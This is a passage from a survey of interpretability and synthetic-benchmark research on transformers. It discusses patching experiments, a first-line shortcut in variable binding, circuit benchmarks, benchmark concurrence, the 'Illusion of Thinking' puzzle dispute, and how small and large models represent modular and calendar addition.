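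The patching experiments also leave out many stories. The recovery score is meaningful only if the model answers the original and changed stories differently, since otherwise the formula may divide by a number close to zero. The team therefore kept only stories in which the top answer changed, up to 30 for each combination of model and chain length, though some combinations had fewer. If long stories passed this filter less often, the ones that remained may be unusual. The model's answers also didn't have to be correct, so a high recovery score shows that a word influenced the answer, but not that the model combined the relations properly.

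Most of the patching used stories containing only brothers and sisters, with one relation changed to a parent, uncle or aunt. In the fine-tuned models, turning "uncle" back into "brother" was much harder than the reverse. The models had learned to pay less attention to siblings, probably because siblings rarely affect the answer. In stories with a normal mix of relations, this asymmetry disappeared, and in the pretrained models, information no longer reached the last token earlier when stories were longer. The finding that information left the changed word earlier held in both kinds of story.

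The discrepancy was larger in Phi-4-Reasoning. On ten-hop stories, the logit lens recovered the right answer from the middle layers up to 50% of the time, but the model's output was right only 10% of the time. The output alone therefore greatly understated what the middle layers contained. The model's top choice was often a blank, "___". The team thinks this may be partly because developers had trained the model with a chat format, which the experiment's prompts did not follow. That is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation, because family words lost some probability in the last layers of almost every model.

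### A shortcut behind a near-perfect score

The patching experiments on CLUTRR took their design from Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (a different Wu from the author of ReCOGS). They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on short programs, such as this one:

```
k=2
b=7
j=k
w=j
#w:
```

The last line is a query for the value of w. The model has to trace w to j and j to k, then output 2, ignoring b. The programs actually used had 17 lines, chains of one to four steps, and whole chains of irrelevant assignments.

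The trained model got over 99.9% of new programs right. Early in training, it guessed numbers and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, when the model learned to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. It learned to follow the chains only much later.

The generator made this shortcut effective. The first line always assigns a number, because there is no earlier variable to refer to. When a later line refers to a variable, the generator chooses which chain to extend with a weight equal to the cube of the chain's length, so a chain of three is 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. The researchers chose this weighting to get long distractors. But chains that start early have the most chances to grow, so the long chains used in the questions often begin on line 1.

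The trained model still uses the shortcut. To show this, the researchers changed the number at the start of a chain and patched states between the original and changed runs. When the answer was on line 1, the number reached the last token after about one layer, far too early for the model to have followed a chain. Patching that one state changed the answer in over 80% of these programs. When the answer was elsewhere, the number moved along the chain in layers 6 to 9, and this slower mechanism overrode the shortcut.

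Accuracy on programs from the same generator doesn't show when the model follows chains and when it uses the shortcut. A researcher who patched only programs with the answer on line 1 would conclude that the model doesn't follow chains at all, and one who left those programs out would never find the shortcut. It would be worth testing whether the override still works on programs from a different generator.

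Good evidence also supports the slower mechanism. One attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) helped with two different steps of the chain, so the model seems to reuse parts instead of learning each step separately. The researchers also found directions in the residual stream that represent numbers and others that represent variable names. Swapping only these directions between runs had the intended effect 92% and 87% of the time, respectively. In four-step programs, however, patching could not trace the number past the second step. The model still answers these programs correctly, so the explanation is incomplete.

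### Tracing a composed sum

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, chose a smaller task and traced more of the computation. Their model looks up the values of variables and adds them. With padding left out, an input looks like this:

`c 1 f 17 a 42 + f 19 =`

Here f is 17, so the answer is 17 + 19 = 36. There are 12 variables, and addition is modulo 59, so sums wrap around like hours on a clock and 40 + 30 is 11. The plus sign comes before the two numbers because this kind of model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it.

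The researchers removed about 30% of the 59² = 3,481 possible pairs of numbers from training, whether the numbers appeared directly or as values of variables. They also kept some variables out of the first position in the sum and others out of the second. The trained model was 99.4% accurate on the missing pairs and 99.6% accurate on variables in new positions.

The transformer has two layers with one attention head each, and only the second layer has a feed-forward network. The answer emerges in three steps:

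1. In the first layer, each number in the assignments picks up the name of the variable before it, so 17 now carries the label f. The equals sign picks up the contents of the sum, f and 19.
2. In the second layer, the equals sign looks for a number labelled f and finds 17. It copies both 17 and 19 into its own state.
3. The feed-forward network turns this state into 36.

If the input gives both numbers directly, the equals sign position copies those instead, and the third step is the same. This is composition in a fairly literal sense, because the same adding mechanism handles both kinds of input.

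The adding mechanism uses waves. For the numbers n and m, a unit in the feed-forward network receives roughly

cos(2πkn/59 + α) + cos(2πkm/59 + β),

where k sets how fast the wave repeats and α and β shift it. Call the two angles x and y. In an idealised version, the unit squares this sum, and the result contains 2 cos x cos y, which equals cos(x + y) + cos(x − y). The part with x + y depends only on n + m and repeats every 59, which is just what addition on a 59-hour clock requires. Many such waves together single out the right answer.

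#### The evidence for this account

In the best test of the adding mechanism, Exoo and colleagues ran it alone, bypassing the rest of the model and feeding it every pair of numbers. It got all but two of the 3,481 sums right (99.94%). Probes could recover the answer from the state after the feed-forward network, but not from the state before it. That earlier state was almost identical for sums with the same numbers, whether or not they used variables.

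The evidence for the lookup is more indirect, mainly attention patterns and calculations from the weights showing that attention favors matching variable names. Nobody swapped the label f for the label a to see whether the model would fetch 42 instead of 17. I expect it would, but patching makes this experiment possible, and running it would strengthen the case.

The model learned to add plain numbers first, within about 5,000 training steps, and then suddenly learned to look up variables. Sums with b in the second place failed until about step 15,000 because attention from the equals sign to b was too weak. (The paper describes these sums as held out of training, but elsewhere gives 14 + b as an example of what the model had seen, so it is unclear how new they were.) In a second training run, the last sums the model learned were those with k in the first place. The detailed analysis covers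 only one run, of a model the researchers had simplified to make it easier to analyse, so it shows one way a transformer can combine these two skills.

### Testing the methods on known circuits

Researchers could check the adding mechanism in that model completely because it has only 3,481 possible inputs. In larger models, they often use automatic methods to search for a *circuit*, the components that carry out a computation. To test these methods, they need models whose circuits they already know.

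Tracr compiles a RASP program into a transformer with a known circuit, but the transformer is very artificial, with most of its weights at zero. For *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, most of them from RASP programs. During training, they swapped internal states between inputs in both the program and the network, and penalised the network when the two gave different outputs.

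Earlier versions of this method swapped only the components that were supposed to belong to the circuit, so they could miss activity elsewhere in the network. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and one component of the network does this correctly while a second adds x and a third subtracts it again. The output is always right, and swapping the first component has the right effect, so the test doesn't detect the other two. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by also swapping the components outside the circuit and requiring that the output stay the same.

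They then tested five search methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which finds connections by intervening on them, did clearly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which components to switch off. Earlier comparisons on circuits people had worked out by hand had shown little difference between the two. Edge attribution patching did poorly in its basic form, but an improved version did about as well as ACDC.

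The ranking may partly reflect how the researchers trained the models. Subnetwork probing and basic attribution patching rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models and suggest that training the models to perfection caused this. If so, the training put these two methods at a disadvantage they might not have on an ordinary model.

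The circuits are also known less firmly than one might hope. Only components in the circuit mattered when the researchers replaced states with averages, but components outside it also had effects when they set states to zero. Many researchers distrust zeroing, so those effects may reflect the intervention more than the circuits. Each model also runs only one small algorithm. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on such easy cases can't be trusted on large models. That seems reasonable, apart from the problem with gradients, but success on these cases is much weaker evidence that a method will work on large models.

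### Explanations that fail on new data

An explanation that matches a model on thousands of inputs can still be wrong about new ones. Researchers usually have to simplify a model to explain it, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its states vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether simplified versions of a model generalise as the original does.

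Researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings of matching brackets, such as `([]{})`, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The trained models seem to compute the nesting depth at each position in the first layer, then use attention in the second layer to find the most recent bracket at the current depth.

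Attention compares a vector at the current position with vectors at earlier positions. Friedman and colleagues reduced these vectors in the second layer to as few as four dimensions, and the simplified model still made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect but the simplified model often made different predictions, so someone relying on the simplified model would have expected failures that didn't happen.

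A simplified model can also generalise better than the original. Another simplification made each position attend only to its best match instead of spreading its attention. It matched the original on both familiar and new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so agreement on one generalisation split did not guarantee agreement on another. Relying on this simplification would have overstated the original model's reliability.

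The errors suggest that the reduced vectors failed because they captured whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth but lost finer distinctions. Parity alone is often enough for easy strings but not for unfamiliar ones. The researchers had also chosen which dimensions to keep by looking at training data. Including unusual strings at that stage might help, but this kind of simplification would still tend to drop features that account for little of the variation, and such features can matter a great deal for generalisation.

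The problem also appeared in somewhat larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java, although deeper nesting within Java made no noticeable difference. The effect was largest for an attention head that seems to help copy names from earlier in a program. With that head simplified, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions for repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in a language it was not trained on.

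## Do scores on synthetic tasks predict scores elsewhere?

If we use a synthetic task to choose between models, a model that does better on it should also do better on other tests of the same skill. The scores can differ, since one test may be harder, but the order of the models should be similar. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) call this agreement *concurrence* in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* In the evidence so far, synthetic tests of compositional generalisation often rank the same models differently, though that evidence comes from few and mostly old models.

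### A small ranking

These are average scores for four models on one generalisation split from each of three datasets. GeoQuery contains human-written questions about geography, which the model has to turn into database queries.

| Model | COGS | GeoQuery | SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 82.9% | 91.0% | 34.1% |
| BART | 78.6% | 77.1% | 1.6% |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 56.1% | 56.7% | 1.2% |
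| LSTM, one direction | 21.3% | 46.5% | 6.7% |

Kendall's τ is a common measure of concurrence. It is the number of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. COGS and GeoQuery rank all the models in the same order, so their τ is 1. On SCAN, the LSTM ranks above BART and the transformer instead of below them, while the other four pairs keep their order, so the concurrence between COGS and SCAN is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

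That figure is fragile because BART and the transformer are only 0.4 points apart on SCAN. If another training run reversed their order, τ would fall to zero.

### Eighteen tests of one skill

The scores come from *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, in which Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) measured concurrence for tests of compositional generalisation. They used two synthetic datasets, SCAN and COGS, and two datasets of human-written questions, GeoQuery and Spider, in which models turn the questions into database queries. They divided the data in eight ways, producing 18 splits. Besides the four models above, they trained a bidirectional LSTM and Neural-BTG, a parser-based model built for this kind of generalisation.

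| Splits compared | Average concurrence |
|---|---|
| A split with itself, across training runs | 0.76 |
| Two human-written | 0.54 |
| Two synthetic | 0.22 |
| One synthetic, one human-written | 0.19 |

The average concurrence over all 153 pairs of splits was 0.22. Only ten pairs reached 0.7, the level the researchers counted as high, and seven of those were pairs of human-written splits. Splitting different datasets the same way didn't raise concurrence much. For example, all four datasets had a split that tested longer outputs or inputs, and the concurrence between these splits ranged from −0.09 to 0.54.

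The higher agreement between the two human-written datasets, GeoQuery and Spider, may reflect their shared task rather than the fact that people wrote them. Both turn questions into database queries, while SCAN's outputs are actions and COGS's are logical forms. On the length splits, agreement was higher between COGS and GeoQuery (0.54) than between GeoQuery and Spider (0.23). The low figure for synthetic data may largely reflect SCAN, which supplies eight of the ten synthetic splits and is therefore involved in 44 of the 45 synthetic pairs.

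High agreement between two splits doesn't prove that they test the same skill either. One of the highest agreement values, 0.84, was between GeoQuery's ordinary random split and a Spider split with unfamiliar query templates. A model that is better at learning database queries in general would do well on both, whether or not it can generalize compositionally.

Sun and colleagues also measured concurrence for the splits in which they replaced words with invented ones. They report that the replacement improved agreement, but their results are mixed. Among the edited splits, average concurrence fell from 0.49 to 0.41. With SCAN excluded, it rose from 0.63 to 0.66, and agreement with unedited splits went from 0.25 to 0.26. These changes are too small to support much of a conclusion.

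#### How much six models can show

Six models make only 15 pairs, so swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes τ by 0.13. Two unrelated rankings of six models would reach a τ of 0.7 about 3% of the time, which would give about four high values among 153 comparisons by chance. Averaging over training runs, as the study did, should make such chance results rarer. All the models except Neural-BTG date from 2020 or earlier, and four of the six had no pretraining. The study is good evidence that these tests were not interchangeable for those models, but it can't establish how the tests would rank the language models of 2026.

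A larger comparison gave a more favourable result for synthetic data. *Dyna-bAbI* (Tamari, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) compared bAbI, a set of generated stories about people moving around and carrying things, with SQuAD, a widely used set of human-written reading questions. Across about 20 models, scores on the original bAbI tasks hardly correlated with scores on SQuAD. Most models had nearly perfect bAbI scores, so there was little difference to rank them by.

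Tamari and colleagues then trained models on the separate bAbI tasks and tested them on stories that mixed the tasks, for instance by combining pronouns with objects passed from one person to another. The concurrence with SQuAD rose to τ = 0.78. About half the models were pretrained. A test that perfectly separated the pretrained models from the others but ordered the models randomly within each group would reach only about 0.53, so the new tasks evidently also captured some differences within the groups.

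A synthetic test can rank models much as a human-written one does without necessarily measuring the same thing. Liu and colleagues built synthetic benchmarks that had high concurrence with human-written ones despite having little linguistic structure.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine families of generated puzzles. They report that gains in one family did not carry over to others. This fits the low agreement of 2023, but it compares puzzles with other puzzles and provides little evidence about natural tasks.

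### Making the combinations new

The SCAN scores in the first table come from a type of split that Keysers, Schärli and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019). They wanted more realistic sentences without giving up control over what is new in the test. Their method treats the rules that generate a sentence as *atoms* and combinations of these rules as *compounds*. A good split has similar atoms in training and test but very different compounds.

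Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions are "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Every name, verb and question type occurs equally often in both sets, but "who" appears with "direct" in training and with "produce" in the test.

To measure the difference, let p_k be the share of item k in the training data and q_k its share in the test. The divergence is

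D = 1 − Σ_k p_k^α q_k^(1−α).

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. With the lower value, whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often it occurs.

If a test consists of 10% "who directed" and 90% "who produced", and the training data reverses those proportions, the compound divergence is only 0.15. It rises to 0.87 if "who produced" never occurs in training.

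Keysers and colleagues applied this to CFQ, a set of 239,357 generated questions, mostly about films, with matching database queries. A transformer got 98.5% right on random splits, but only 17.9% on splits with atom divergence of at most 0.02 and the highest compound divergence they could find, about 0.7. Accuracy fell just as sharply for an LSTM and another kind of transformer. Across many splits, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained at most 22%.

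#### What the measure leaves open

Even in the three splits with the highest compound divergence, the training queries were on average 73% to 84% as long as the test queries. These splits had almost the same compound divergence, but the models scored between 29% and 37% on the first and below 20% on average over all three. They must have done far worse on the other two, so something that compound divergence doesn't measure has a large effect on scores.

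The measure also depends on the designers' rules. A different grammar for the same sentences would produce different atoms and compounds, which could change a split's divergence. High divergence doesn't guarantee a fair split, since the training data may still fit more than one rule.

CFQ is realistic only compared with SCAN. People ask who directed a film, but few would ask whether five films were "executive produced, edited, directed, and written by a screenwriter's parent". Later researchers applied a version of the method to the query side of GeoQuery and Spider, whose questions were written by people. Sun and colleagues included those splits and the SCAN splits, but none of the ten pairs with high concurrence consisted of two of these splits from different datasets.

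### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, the question of what synthetic scores show became a public argument. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, tested *large reasoning models*, language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They had to solve four kinds of puzzle whose size the researchers could increase step by step:

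- **Tower of Hanoi.** Move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
- **Checker Jumping.** Swap two rows of checkers that can only slide or jump forwards.
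- **Blocks World.** Rearrange stacks of blocks.

Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero on every puzzle. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning than on slightly easier puzzles, although most were well below their output limit. Supplying the solution procedure for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as a sign that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

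#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the results mostly reflected the design of the experiments. One of his objections is clearly correct. With a three-person boat, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, so the models had scored zero on unsolvable puzzles. The revised Apple paper drops these puzzles but understates the problem, explaining that they need a larger boat, which changes the puzzle's structure.

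Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full solution for 12 or perhaps 13 disks, but most models' accuracy collapsed before nine. Lawsen conceded this and suggested that the models stopped before reaching the limit, citing an output in which one model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

That may explain some failures, but not most of them. Shojaee and colleagues point out that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Stopping early to save space would explain an unfinished answer, but not an illegal move before the stopping point.

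In his other experiment, Lawsen asked models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Several, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this with very high accuracy, though he ran few trials. The result shows that a model can know the procedure and still fail to carry it out step by step. The Apple team tested whether models could carry it out, so the failures they found are still real, but they don't necessarily show that the models didn't know the procedure. The program is also a standard exercise, so a model could have memorised it.

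#### What the reruns found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each setting. For Tower of Hanoi, they gave the model the current position each time and asked for only the next few moves. The model still failed with about eight or more disks. This is the best evidence against output limits as the main cause of failure.

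The River Crossing results were very different once the researchers used only solvable puzzles. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, and did worst with four and especially five pairs and a boat for three. It did not collapse as early as most models in the Apple experiments, which had already failed at three pairs. The revised paper relies on that earlier result in its defence.

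It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The researchers present this as success on a highly complex task, which seems too generous. The solution takes 197 crossings but hardly any planning, because two pairs can row over and one pair can row back, repeatedly, until everyone is across.

The contrast between five pairs and 100 supports another of Lawsen's objections, that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. The Apple team partly accepts this and says it uses complexity to compare different sizes of the same puzzle rather than different puzzles.

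He is also right on a smaller point, that the Blocks World prompt asked for the *shortest* solution even though the scoring accepted any valid one. The shortest solution is much harder to find. Similar incidental details mattered in COGS, and rerunning the puzzle without the word "minimum" would show how much this one mattered. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro succeed at block-stacking problems, and that performance stays high when the problems are disguised. At least for this kind of puzzle, the failures of early 2025 look more like a limit of particular models than a fundamental barrier.

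#### Does a sudden drop mean anything?

Utsho and colleagues also found sharp drops in accuracy with the newer models. They argue that genuine step-by-step reasoning should get worse gradually, while reliance on learned patterns should fail abruptly. One reason to doubt this is that, as they describe, each extra disk in Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, so even a small chance of error per move eventually ruins the solution.

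A constant chance of error is still too simple. It would make accuracy fall more slowly than it did in the Apple experiments, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks but began to fail at eight. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose instead that small errors in attention add up over a long task until they tip the model into a wrong token. If c is the length of the task, r the level of noise and q the number of directions in which errors can plausibly go, their formula for accuracy is simplest when q = 2:

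a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The table compares the two ideas. It assumes 95% accuracy with five disks and takes c to be the number of moves. The figures are illustrative calculations, not measurements.

| Disks | Moves | Constant error per move | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% | 95% |
| 6 | 63 | 90% | 52% |
| 7 | 127 | 81% | 16% |
| 8 | 255 | 66% | 4% |

The last column looks like a collapse, although the method is the same for eight disks as for five. A sudden drop is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped reasoning or was never reasoning.

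Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1. The formula fitted well in most cases, with some systematic deviations and one complete failure. (Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, as the paper discloses.) A good fit with two adjustable numbers doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause. The rerun with only a few moves per request also fits this explanation poorly, because shorter answers should give errors less chance to build up. The formula covers repetitive tasks, so it doesn't explain failures on River Crossing, where the model has to search for a plan of only 11 moves.

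The Apple paper still supports a narrower claim than its title suggests, which is that several reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out long, exact procedures in text, even when the prompt contained the procedure. This matters to anyone who wants a model to do such work without a program, but we can't tell from the puzzles alone how often the weakness affects other kinds of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues themselves call the puzzles a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

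### Control or realism

The Apple team had good reason to choose puzzles, because their earlier comparison on mathematics problems was hard to interpret. Models with long reasoning had a small advantage over models without it on an older benchmark, MATH-500, a larger one on a 2024 competition and the largest on the 2025 competition. The newer problems may have been harder and rewarded reasoning more, or fewer of them may have leaked into the training data, which would have hurt the models that relied on memory. People had done better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, which favours the second explanation but doesn't settle the question. With generated puzzles, researchers can change the size of a problem without changing its rules.

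The argument against synthetic tasks is that a cause isolated in one may matter only there. COGS writes meanings in formulas that nobody uses elsewhere, and deleting two symbols from them changed some scores by almost 19 points. Sun and colleagues cite Chaabouni and colleagues (2021), who found that improvements on SCAN may not carry over to natural language, and Dankers and colleagues (2022), who argue that compositionality should be studied in natural language. More control doesn't always produce a clearer answer, either. For example, results conflict on how models use their layers.

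Tamari and colleagues compare synthetic tasks to unit tests, which check one small part of a program. A failure is a warning, but a model that passes still needs to be tried on real data. This seems about right for rankings, though a failure needs checking if an impossible puzzle or a misleading prompt could have caused it.

Researchers can sometimes test a suspected cause of errors on both synthetic and human-written data. For instance, pretrained models were less accurate with invented words in the synthetic benchmark COGS, and also in GeoQuery, where the questions kept the structure that people had given them. Comparing total scores could not have shown that the effect carried over to human-written questions.

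## Do mechanisms found in small models recur in large ones?

Two models can get similar benchmark scores by different methods, so similar scores don't show whether a mechanism found in a small model also exists in a large one. Addition is the best test case because researchers have traced how it is done both in tiny transformers trained only on addition and in language models with billions of parameters. The large models seem to represent numbers much as the small ones do, but they use those representations in a different procedure.

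### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, then worked out from its weights and internal states how it added.

A clock with 12 hours is enough to show the method. Take 8 + 6, which is 2 on a clock.

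1. The model turns each number into an angle and stores the angle's cosine and sine. At 30° per hour, 8 is 240°, stored as (−0.50, −0.87), and 6 is 180°, stored as (−1, 0).
2. It adds the angles with the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The result is (0.50, 0.87), or 60°, which is the position of 2.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the result. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, while 8, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

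The weak point is the last step, because 1 and 3 are only 30° away and still score 0.87. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the model gets around this by using several circles, on which the numbers advance at different speeds. Suppose there is a second circle with 150° per hour:

| Possible answer | First circle | Second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
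| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

With the first circle alone, the right answer leads the next best by 0.13. With both, it leads by 1.00.

The trained model used five circles. Removing any one of them from the output scores made the predictions clearly worse, and removing everything except the five made them better. A sum of five cosine waves explained 95% of the variation in the output scores. When Nanda and colleagues blocked the ten directions that carry the circles (a sine and a cosine for each), the model did worse than uniform guessing.

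The model also showed *grokking*, memorising the training pairs early but becoming able to add new pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Because the researchers knew what to look for, they could see the circles forming between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, when the model still did badly on new pairs and its scores alone did not reveal this progress.

Other small networks have learned similar solutions. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports one in a recurrent network, and the model that Exoo and colleagues trained to look up and add numbers also used waves. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports that a few waves were sufficient and necessary in networks trained on modular addition and subtraction.

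### One task, two procedures

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that a small change in a model's design can change the procedure it learns. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one that gave every token the same attention. Both learned the task perfectly, but the first used the method above, which the paper calls the Clock, and the second used another, the Pizza.

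The Pizza method averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the average of 8 and 6 lies at 210°, slightly inside the circle. For 1 + 1, which also makes 2, the average is at 30°, directly opposite. For 11 + 3 it is at 30° again, halfway to the centre. All pairs that make 2 fall on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the average is on. If w is the angle per step, the score for answer c is

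|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Clock's score is the second factor alone. The first factor is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. For example, 4 and 10 average to the centre, and so do 1 and 7, so the network needs other circles to distinguish the answer to 4 + 10, which is 2, from the answer to 1 + 7, which is 8.

Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the methods apart. When they kept a single circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula only 75%. With three circles, this network got 91% of sums right, compared with 100% for the network with ordinary attention.

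They think the difference arises because the Clock has to multiply numbers, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which the feed-forward layers compute easily. When they blended the two kinds of attention in different proportions, the networks switched fairly sharply from one method to the other, at a point that depended on the network's width.

Many of their networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had numbers arranged in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. In the others, the numbers lay on lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The two claims are hard to reconcile, though the strict cut-off for circularity may have excluded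 networks that were nearly circular.

#### Are they really different?

Two papers from 2025, with the same two lead authors, argue that the procedures are much more alike than this suggests. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined two of the original trained networks, one of each kind. In both, the input to the feed-forward layer formed the same flat disc, the pattern expected from the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

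That is good evidence that the two networks are alike at this point in the computation, but it doesn't by itself explain why their outputs differed in the 2023 tests. The supporting proof also assumes that each neuron receives one wave for a and one for b, which is less obviously true of networks without circles.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, go further and claim that networks with one to four layers all share one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem gives a way to find a sum modulo 12 from its remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4. For 8 + 6, both remainders are 2, and 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders. In the approximate version, each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on that circle, and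 the right answer is the one number in every group. The number of circles required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

McCracken and colleagues accept that the details can differ, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. Both sides could be right, because a mechanism may recur at one level of description and not at another. This distinction also matters when comparing a small model with a large one.

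### How a language model adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. Results from small networks had suggested that a language model would instead add angles on a circle with 12 positions. This was plausible because language models do arrange the months in a circle internally.

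Their main method refined causal patching by first finding a small part of the internal state that carries one piece of information, then copying only that part between runs. Just before the feed-forward network in layer 18, they could change either the starting month or the number of months with over 95% success. After that network, success for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the model had combined the two. They found the same pattern for weekdays, hours and plain addition.

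They then patched between tasks, copying the relevant part of the state from `6+8=` into a question about months. The model tended to answer "February". For months, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without any intervention. They also copied the state from the August question into an unrelated sum. The model never named a month, and in more than 60% of cases it gave the expected total, here 14, or that total plus 100.

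This second test also showed that many errors arose after the model had computed the correct total. For example, when asked which month is twenty months after October, the model might name the wrong month even though its state contained the correct total, 30. Patching recovered the correct total for 63% of the month questions the model got wrong.

Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents the total with waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. The wave with period 10 identifies the last digit, and the longer waves show roughly how large the number is. None has period 12. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer-18 feed-forward network, perform much of this computation for all four tasks. They form clusters that each handle one period.

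The waves may explain the extra 100. All six periods divide 100 exactly, so the waves have the same values at 14 and 114. This is consistent with the researchers' suggestion that the model never needs to represent the hundreds in a calendar question.

| | Small transformer, modulo 113 | Llama-3.1-8B, months |
|---|---|---|
| Training | One task | General text |
| Numbers represented as | Points on circles | Points on circles |
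| Circles repeat every | 113 numbers | 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers |
| Wrapping around | Automatic, because angles wrap | A separate later step |

The model represents months in a circle, but the circle for the answer does not appear reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. A researcher who had looked only at how the model represents months would probably have concluded that it adds the same way the small networks do.

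However, the waves may not be the whole mechanism. To steer the model's answers by changing them, Feucht and colleagues had to make them ten times as strong as usual. The result also comes from a single model, Llama-3.1-8B, and may depend on its training. The model could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, and one with more practice at that might learn a more direct method.

#### Other accounts of the same skill

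Three earlier studies describe addition in pretrained models in different terms. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J and two other language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles like these with a straight line for size. They argued that the models add using a version of the Clock. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) instead described arithmetic in models such as Llama-3-8B as a large collection of heuristics, each of which applies to some sums and slightly raises the scores of certain answers. Anthropic (2025) traced two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one that estimates the size of the total and one that works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first path would narrow the answer to the nineties and the second would supply the 5.

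These accounts overlap more than their names suggest. A neuron that responds to totals ending in 4 is a heuristic on its own, but a group of such neurons for different digits can form a wave with period 10, which supplies the last digit. The waves with longer periods could serve as the approximate path. But the studies used different models and methods, so the idea that they describe the same mechanism is still a conjecture.

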